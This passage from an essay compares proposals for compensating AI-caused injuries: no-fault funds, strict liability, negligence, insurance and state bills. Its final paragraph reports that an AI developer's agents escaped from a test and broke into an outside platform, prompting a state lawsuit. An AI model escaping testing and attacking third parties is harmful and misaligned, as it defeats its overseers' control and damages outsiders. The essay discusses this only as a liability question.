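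Schwartz's interviews explain better how a lawsuit can change an organisation. The risk manager of a supermarket chain told him that senior managers often rejected costly safety proposals if the only benefit was customer goodwill, but usually agreed once shown that the proposal would have prevented a recent claim. The chain also, in effect, applied experience rating to its own stores by charging each one for its accidents, which reduced the store manager's bonus.

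Sometimes a single verdict was enough to prompt a safety improvement. In 1983 a jury awarded $2.1 million to the widow of a man who had died in a head-on crash on California's Pacific Coast Highway. Local property owners and the city of Santa Monica had been asking for years for something to separate the lanes. Days after the verdict, the state announced that it would build a barrier.

Lawsuits also drive products off the market, which Sugarman saw as a perverse effect. He was probably right about Bendectin, apparently the only effective drug for nausea in pregnancy. Its manufacturer won almost every case that blamed the drug for birth defects, but withdrew it because the lawsuits were so expensive to fight. Monsanto said it decided not to sell a substitute for asbestos because it feared future claims, but the Environmental Protection Agency had already identified that product as a possible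 carcinogen.

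## Which AI compensation schemes resemble his, and where do they part from it?

Most proposed schemes for AI injuries are no-fault, like Sugarman's. But they are narrower than his, and most cover only one kind of accident, usually self-driving car crashes. They also differ in who should pay, which matters because a company that pays for its own accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Few of these proposals show Sugarman's influence. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin 2019) comes closest. A draft thanks "Steve Sugarman" for comments but cites none of his work, although Rabin knew it well enough to publish an essay about it in 2021. *Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl 2019) never mentions Sugarman, and Pearl says the article is not a verdict on tort law as a whole. *Navigating the future* (Totaro and Raso 2025), from the Brookings Institution,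 doesn't mention him either. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran 2025) cites Yoshikawa's *Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which proposes a plan much like Sugarman's.

### The vaccine programme

Pearl, Tran, and Totaro and Raso all draw on the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. In the 1980s, several vaccine manufacturers came close to financial ruin because of lawsuits and threatened to stop production. Congress feared a shortage of childhood vaccines, so it created the program, with a fund for injuries suffered after September 1988.

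A small tax on every dose pays for the vaccine injury fund. As Pearl describes the process, an injured person files a petition with the Court of Federal Claims, and an official called a special master decides it. A published table lists particular injuries and how soon after the vaccination each must appear. If the injury matches the table, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant has to prove that it did. In either case, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000. Claimants must try the fund first, but they can still sue if they are unhappy with the result.

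People filed more than 12,000 claims in the first three decades, which Pearl takes as a sign that the programme has at least partly met its goals. This is weak evidence, because the number of claims doesn't show how many people received money or how long they waited. Abraham and Rabin are warier, citing Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that schemes like this one had gradually taken on the adversarial practices of the courtroom.

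Vaccines also differ from AI in how much deterrence a compensation fund gives up if it is financed by a flat tax, which ignores each manufacturer's safety record. The loss is small for vaccines, because a properly made vaccine will still injure a few people and its manufacturer can do little about it. It would be much larger for self-driving cars, because companies constantly revise driving software and some will do so better than others.

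### Who pays

Yoshikawa's plan, modeled on New Zealand's accident scheme, is the closest to Sugarman's. It would cover all accidental injuries, abolish tort claims for them, and be funded by general taxes, alongside safety regulation. It is still narrower than what Sugarman wanted, because it would not cover someone who cannot work after an illness such as a stroke.

Tran would also use public money, but only for harm from regulatory sandboxes, programmes that let companies test new products under official supervision with some legal rules suspended. In a longer paper, *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran argues that a government shares responsibility for the harm if it takes an active part in such tests. Public funding would also help small companies in poorer countries, which may not be able to pay victims themselves. Tran has not settled whether the scheme should replace lawsuits or supplement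 them.

Several writers would make the car industry and its customers pay. Schroll (2015), in *Splitting the Bill*, suggested a national insurance fund for self-driving cars. Pearl later proposed a fund financed by a tax on each sale of a fully automated car, split between buyer and seller. Totaro and Raso suggest a fund that charges manufacturers by the miles their cars drive, perhaps with federal money as well. Pearl's fund and Totaro and Raso's would both be voluntary.

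Abraham and Rabin would make their scheme compulsory once 25% of registered vehicles can drive without a human ready to take over. Manufacturers would then pay, with few exceptions, for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of these cars. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to physical injuries from AI in general, including medical AI and robots. He leaves out financial advice because a market crash hits everyone at once, so insurers can't spread the loss.

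| Plan | What it pays for | Who pays | Can victims sue the company? | What keeps products safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarman (1989) | Illness and injury from any cause | Employers and Social Security | No | Regulation, markets and ordinary prudence |
| Yoshikawa | All accidental injuries | Taxpayers | No | Regulation |
| Tran | Harm from supervised AI tests | Taxpayers | Undecided | Supervision of the tests |
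| Pearl | Injuries and deaths in self-driving car crashes | Buyers and sellers, through a flat tax | Yes, if they refuse the fund's offer | Regulation, and the lawsuits that remain |
| Totaro and Raso | Injuries and deaths in self-driving car crashes | Manufacturers that join, perhaps with federal help | Yes, if they stay out of the fund | Regulation, and the lawsuits that remain |
| Abraham and Rabin | Injuries from the operation of self-driving cars | Manufacturers, eventually according to their own claims | Only for punitive damages | The cost of claims |
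| Logue | Physical injuries from AI | Manufacturers and companies that deploy AI | No | The cost of injuries |

Suppose two carmakers have equal sales, but the first company's cars cause $30 million of injuries a year and the second's cause $10 million. The first could redesign its braking software and halve its injuries, preventing $15 million of harm a year. If each company pays for its own claims, the redesign is worth up to $15 million a year to the first company. If they split the bill by market share, the total falls from $40 million to $25 million and the first company saves half the difference, $7.5 million. With ten companies of equal sales, it would save $1.5 million. If taxpayers pay, it saves nothing, and the redesign depends on regulators, customers or the consciences of the company's managers.

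Abraham and Rabin would first base each company's contribution on its market share, because there may not be enough early claims to measure each company's record, and would later base it on the company's own payouts. The safety incentive would therefore be weak at first. But this phase could be short, because there should be years of crash records by the time a quarter of American vehicles drive themselves.

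Pearl's flat tax gives a company even less reason to improve, but it would be cheap. She estimates that $270 a car would cover about $2 billion a year in claims if Americans bought 7.4 million self-driving cars annually. Her calculation, which she calls "exceedingly rough", assumes that accidents fall by 94% but mistakenly keeps only 3% of today's deaths and injuries instead of 6%. Correcting this doubles the bill to nearly $4 billion and the tax to about $530. She also prices every non-fatal injury at $7,000, the average for mild and moderate ones. Even a tax of $1,000 would be small compared with the price of a new car.

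The schemes also differ in generosity. Abraham and Rabin's scheme would pay nearly all medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages, up to $500,000 for permanent injuries and up to $1 million for a death. They want the payments to be large partly because having to pay them makes manufacturers careful. Sugarman relied on regulators for safety, so he could offer more modest benefits. Abraham and Rabin admit that their high limit on lost wages would make poorer car buyers help pay for cover that only high earners could use in full.

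### Should the victim's own insurance pay?

Logue's reason for charging companies is also an argument against how Sugarman wanted to fund benefits. Health and disability insurers don't adjust their premiums for the AI products a customer uses, so the customer saves nothing on insurance by choosing a safer product. A riskier choice adds to everyone else's premiums, and Logue calls this added cost the "first-party insurance externality" (first-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses).

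In a hypothetical market with two household robots, Model A injures one owner in 1,000 each year and Model B injures one in 2,000. An average injury costs $40,000 in treatment and lost pay, which comes to $40 a year per owner for Model A and $20 for Model B. Model B costs $15 a year more to make. If the owners' insurers cover the injuries and charge everyone the same premium, Model A looks $15 cheaper. If the manufacturers have to pay, they will add $40 to the price of Model A and $20 to the price of Model B, and Model B becomes $5 cheaper.

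Abraham and Rabin had made much the same argument about cars. For insurance premiums to influence car design, buyers would have to find out what each model costs to insure and take that into account. Manufacturers would then have to notice the lost sales and work out that premiums were the cause. Nobody wants to be injured by a robot, whoever pays the hospital, so Sugarman could reply that buyers would choose safer robots anyway. But they could do so only if they knew which robots were more dangerous, and Logue thinks cognitive biases would mislead them even then.

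Geistfeld (2026), the reporter (lead drafter) of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Most people already have health insurance. If AI companies become strictly liable for injuries, they will buy liability insurance for many of the same losses and pass on the cost in their prices, so customers will pay for overlapping cover. In the robot example, switching to Model B saves $5 per owner after accounting for its higher production cost. If the extra insurance costs more than $5 per robot, the owners are worse off even though fewer of them get hurt.

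This is a good objection to strict liability in the courts, but a compensation fund can avoid part of the problem. Abraham and Rabin cite RAND Corporation research which found that legal fees consumed 45 cents of every dollar spent on car accident lawsuits. In another RAND study, the overhead of a true no-fault scheme was about seven cents on the dollar. Abraham and Rabin would also let health insurers reclaim from the fund what they had spent on a victim, which should lower health premiums, though processing the claims would cost something.

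Sugarman's 1987 compromise avoided the duplication more directly, by making sick pay and health insurance pay first. Abraham and Rabin chose the opposite order because they wanted manufacturers to bear the full cost. Their approach is worth the extra administration only if the incentive prevents enough injuries, and the workers' compensation studies give some reason to think it could prevent a meaningful number.

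### The same injury from two causes

Suppose a self-driving van knocks down one cyclist and a van with a human driver knocks down another. Each cyclist breaks a hip and loses a year's pay of $50,000. Under Abraham and Rabin's scheme, the first cyclist would normally receive the $50,000 and almost all medical costs, plus a further sum if the injury is permanent. In most states the second has to prove that the driver was careless, and might get nothing from him if he had swerved to avoid a child. A third person who breaks a hip in the bath at home has nobody to claim from. Under Sugarman's full plan, all three would receive income and health benefits on the same terms.

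The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund raised the same difficulty. Congress created it eleven days after the 2001 attacks, partly to protect the airlines from lawsuits that might have ruined them. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) notes that governments have used such funds for various purposes, including supporting ailing industries. According to Pearl, this one had practically unlimited federal money for people who were physically injured and for the families of the dead, if they gave up the right to sue. Sugarman and Rabin criticised it for singling out one class of victim. The family of someone killed in a robbery that morning could not claim from it, although their loss might have been just as great.

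Abraham and Rabin can defend treating the cyclists unequally. The first cyclist gives up the right to sue in exchange for a more certain payment, and having to pay for the injury encourages the manufacturer to build safer vans. But that incentive depends on what the manufacturer pays and has little to do with what the cyclist receives. A government could charge manufacturers for every injury and put the money into a general benefit system that treats all three people alike. Sugarman's fuel-tax plan similarly charged dangerous drivers more, though it covered only car crashes. None of the other plans in the table combines charges of this kind with general benefits.

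### What counts as an AI injury?

A separate scheme for AI also needs rules about which injuries it covers. Abraham and Rabin exclude cars that need a human to take over on request, because every crash could lead to a dispute about whether the human or the car was driving. They include brake failures in fully automated cars, so that nobody has to work out whether the brakes or the software caused the crash. A cyclist who rides into the back of a car that is stopping properly gets nothing. Neither does an owner who was injured because they carelessly failed to install a software update, although the fund would have to prove this.

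Crashes between automated and ordinary cars are harder to deal with. Abraham and Rabin consider letting people in the ordinary car claim from the manufacturer of the automated one, even if their own driver was at fault. That would push manufacturers to design cars that can avoid bad drivers. But a drunk driver could also receive compensation from a company whose car worked properly. Abraham and Rabin call this "a powerful concern" and suggest excluding the worst cases.

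With medical AI, it is likely to be even harder to work out how much of the harm the AI caused. A program might miss a tumour on a scan, and the radiologist might agree with it. The patient was already ill, and an earlier diagnosis might have helped a little or a great deal. A scheme like Logue's would have to decide how much of the harm came from the AI. A list of presumed injuries, like the one for vaccines, would help little, because a late diagnosis leaves no distinctive injury. Under Sugarman's system, nobody would have to determine the AI's share, which is probably the best practical argument for that system.

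### Opting out, weak regulators and secrecy

Voluntary funds may also lose their safest members. Suppose a fund taxes every company $500 a car, and one company's cars cause only $200 of injuries each. If leaving the fund frees it from the tax, that company may prefer to leave and handle its own claims. The average injury cost among the remaining companies then rises, the tax goes up, and the next safest company has a reason to leave. Abraham and Rabin also feared that companies with dangerous designs might join a scheme to escape lawsuits instead of redesigning their cars. Compulsory membership prevents both problems, and charging companies for their own claims removes much of the incentive for either.

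Pearl accepts that a fund could make manufacturers less careful, so she would have the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, run it. To join, companies would have to share safety data and make the improvements the agency asked for, such as installing a security patch by a set date. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on harm from AI agents by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a similar bargain. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose how they work, and the net is no-fault compensation. Pearl's fund combines no-fault compensation with an incentive for companies to meet safety conditions.

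This is close to Sugarman's division of labour between benefits and regulators. Abraham and Rabin doubt that NHTSA could do its part. They cite a 2015 government audit of its handling of faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars. The auditors found that NHTSA's staff lacked training in statistics and that it failed to verify the data it received. But General Motors sold those cars while injured people could sue it, so the episode gives little reason to rely on lawsuits either.

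Barring lawsuits could also keep a company's mistakes secret, because a court can force a defendant to hand over documents and a compensation fund usually can't. Abraham and Rabin would still allow claims for punitive damages where state law permits them, as Sugarman did in his compromise. Totaro and Raso would leave criminal and civil investigations in place and ask Congress to decide which safety data to publish. But lawsuits don't guarantee openness. Pearl describes relatives of September 11 victims who turned down the fund because they wanted the airlines to explain in court how the hijackers got through security. Almost all settled, and none of their cases went to trial.

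## Do his reasons against deterrence hold for AI developers?

Most of Sugarman's reasons are weaker for a large AI developer than for a driver or a doctor. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ many lawyers and decide deliberately when to release a model. But an AI system could do more damage than its developer could pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent damage on that scale. His reasons are much stronger for small businesses that use somebody else's model, such as a shop with a chatbot on its website.

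### Knowledge and competence

Sugarman thought many people don't know what tort law requires of them, but a large developer can pay someone to find out. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a company's chief lawyer could tell management that careful testing and good safeguards will help protect the company in court. A small firm may have nobody to make that argument. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) draws the same contrast about state AI laws, which large labs have compliance teams to follow.

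But even good lawyers can't say exactly what the law requires, because courts have barely begun to decide. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a service, which falls under negligence, or a product, which falls under partly stricter rules. Many cases also end before a court has to settle that question. In 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia to sue Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and four others.

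Sugarman also doubted that the threat of liability could improve incompetent people. AI developers employ highly capable engineers, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers don't fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. The threat of liability can't make a company fix a fault that nobody knows how to fix, but it might persuade the company to delay the release.

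Gabriel Weil, a law professor, uses this problem to argue for strict liability. As Ramakrishnan describes Weil's argument, a court deciding a negligence claim asks whether the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. If a model does something that current science could neither predict nor prevent, there was no such precaution and the victim loses. Under strict liability the company would pay anyway, so it would have to consider that risk before deciding to build or release the model.

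Ramakrishnan replies that releasing an unpredictable model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. His reply is a good answer to the claim that courts can't examine the decision to release a model, but it doesn't fully answer Weil on incentives, because a company could still avoid paying damages if the jury thought the release was a reasonable risk.

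### Other reasons to be careful

Self-preservation does little to restrain AI developers, since a company's head is in no danger when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself. It would matter only when the risk is a catastrophe large enough to threaten the developers too. Even then, a company that expects its rivals to go ahead may see little point in holding back.

Reputation is a more promising motive for caution. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a powerful model because of its hacking abilities, though no court had ordered it to. Ramakrishnan thinks fear of lawsuits may be part of why AI companies take such risks seriously, but we can't tell from one decision how much that fear matters.

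Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the fear of losing customers restrains a company much less when the people it harms aren't its customers. If an AI agent hacks a hospital that never bought anything from the developer, the hospital can't respond by taking its business elsewhere.

Lawsuits can also create the bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear a lawsuit's damage to their reputation more than the money they might lose. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Sugarman treated reputation as a substitute for lawsuits, but here the lawsuit is one way the public learns what a company may have done.

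The same publicity gives a company a reason not to look for problems. If its researchers find a danger and it releases the model anyway, their report becomes evidence that the company knew of the danger, and a jury may add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because outsiders depend on the developers to discover the risks. Strict liability would only partly help, since evidence of what the company knew could still increase the award.

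This is probably the best modern example of what Sugarman called perverse behaviour, and it comes from Ramakrishnan, who argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he wanted regulators as well, because highly dangerous capabilities were now emerging.

### Proving fault and cause

Negligence may be hard to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence. Independent experts may be reluctant to testify, since many used to work for the large labs or depend on them for model access. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful.

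Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence law to some harms that it now mostly excludes. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, for example, the customer may have no claim, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. He would make developers take care to prevent behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Sugarman's benefits would not cover purely financial losses, since they were for people who were ill or injured.

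Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), are more optimistic about proof. They argue that courts can often judge a company's conduct or its product's design without knowing why the AI made a particular decision. They would use different rules, including negligence, product liability and strict liability, for different kinds of AI and harm. This suits a technology that both drives cars and talks to teenagers, but the parties could then also fight over which rule applies.

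None of these proposals removes the need to prove cause. A person who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot may have been ill for years, and the family must still show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot. With deliberate misuse, the victim must also link the developer to harm that a criminal inflicted.

Ball thinks liability is a particularly bad way to deal with misuse. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company for it, and Ball expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. He also fears that victims will sue whoever has the most money. If a small start-up builds a harmful agent on Anthropic's model, Anthropic is the obvious target, however little it had to do with the harm. Juries without expertise would then set the safety rules for the whole industry.

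The comparison with phone companies is imperfect because AI developers train their models to give advice and can more easily refuse suspicious requests. Ball himself says developers should take primary responsibility for monitoring for illicit requests, although they often can't do this once they have released a model for anyone to download. He would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse if they pass regular audits by private bodies licensed by the government, unless they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. His plan might make developers more careful, but it would leave some victims with nobody to sue and offer them no benefits in return.

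Victims may also end up with some of the blame that jurors want to put on the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping and an accidental deletion of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks in both cases, 36% assigned the AI some blame in at least one case.

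The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share shifted to the victim or the user. The figure falls to 27% after allowing for a proportional increase in everyone's share.

One participant had put 10% of the fault on the victim, 15% on the AI and 40% on the deployer. In the second round, the participant could no longer assign fault to the AI, but still lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

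In a third round, the researchers explained rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change who pays, but the explanation rarely moved participants across the threshold. The study had no group that answered the same question twice, so some of the shift may have come from second thoughts. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with each other. Still, the result favours the part of Sugarman's 1987 compromise that would have stopped courts from reducing awards because of the victim's own carelessness.

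### When the developer cannot pay

Sugarman's complaint that insurance weakens the threat of a lawsuit still applies to a small business whose insurer doesn't ask which AI it uses. It applies less to a large developer, which can pay for ordinary accidents itself, and according to Trout, insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. The threat is still limited for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

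Suppose a new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so a $3 million precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a developer worth $10 billion is what lawyers call "judgment-proof", because it can't pay for harm beyond that amount. Its expected loss is only $1 million, so skipping the precaution saves it $2 million on average.

A compensation fund could pay the victims, but it would not fix the developer's incentive. If ten companies split the cost equally, the precaution would save this developer only $500,000. Basing each company's contribution on its past claims, which works reasonably well for car crashes, wouldn't help either, because the developer may have no claims until the catastrophe that bankrupts it.

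| Who pays for the catastrophe | What the precaution saves the developer | Is it worth $3 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, if it could pay in full | $5 million | Yes |
| The developer, up to its $10 billion value | $1 million | No |
| A fund shared equally by ten companies | $500,000 | No |
| An insurer that ignores the precaution | Nothing | No |
| An insurer that covers everything and prices the risk correctly | $5 million | Yes |

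Compulsory insurance could work because the developer pays premiums before anything goes wrong, but the law would have to require a lot of cover. With $20 billion of insurance, the developer's expected cost would be $2 million in premiums plus $1 million in expected losses of its own, so it would only break even by taking the precaution.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only. He would encourage the few major developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would not let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary. The insurer could inspect the developers' safety measures and set their premiums accordingly. But Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Nobody knows the real odds of an AI catastrophe.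 If the insurer in the example thought the chance was 1 in 50,000, it would charge only $1 million for the risk, and the developer would again skip the precaution.

Weil has suggested punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the same fault also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million accident first. Punitive damages of $4 billion for that accident would add $4 million to the developer's expected costs, enough to make the precaution worthwhile. But the award would be 400 times the harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

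Ramakrishnan argues that negligence deals with possible bankruptcy better than strict liability does. Suppose the only available safeguard costs $500,000 and would limit the damage to $20 billion. Under strict liability, the developer goes bankrupt either way, so the safeguard saves it nothing. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the developer had been careful because it used the safeguard, which would save the company. This is an advantage, but the developer still has no reason to spend more than $1 million.

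### Two opposite bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI had acted on its own. If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them.

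The bill would exempt independent businesses that only use the model, though they could still be liable under other laws. It would also stop developers from shifting their liability under the bill to those businesses by contract. This makes sense, because a small business can do little to test or change a model it buys. But the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so the $10 billion company in the example would still skip the precaution.

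Illinois considered a bill that would have done almost the opposite. Cutinello, a reporter for The Daily Line, described Senate Bill 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters of roughly the same size, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while allowing people to use the technology.

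Sugarman would have given victims benefits in exchange for giving up the right to sue, while this bill offered them only documents. The bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

Illinois instead passed a safety law that requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and have yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported in July. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* says amendments moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law creates no civil liability. Victims therefore kept their existing claims but gained no new ones.

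### Are the regulators ready?

Regulators have a big advantage over courts because they can act before anyone is hurt. In the earlier example, a 1-in-10 chance of a $50 million fine for skipping the precaution would cost the developer $5 million on average, so it would buy the precaution. If it didn't, it could easily afford the fine.

The European Union has moved partly in this direction. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and cause. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU still allows lawsuits. Nguyen and colleagues note that it applies strict liability to AI products released from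 9 December 2026.

The United States is further from having the regulators Sugarman's plan needed. California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but Ramakrishnan still calls American oversight of these models "anemic". Ball doubts that a central agency would do much better. Congress has not properly funded the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support its work. The case for abolishing lawsuits now is weaker because the regulators meant to replace them have barely started.

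### What lawsuits can reach

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The case shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for its system even when a careless human was behind the wheel. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, while sick pay would have started within days.

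California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Even Ball thinks a developer should be liable if its model escapes from testing and harms outsiders, and the protection he proposes would not cover such a case. The suit is too recent to show whether it will make OpenAI or anyone else more careful. It is also closer to regulation than to the claims Sugarman wanted to abolish, because the state brought it and nobody was physically injured.
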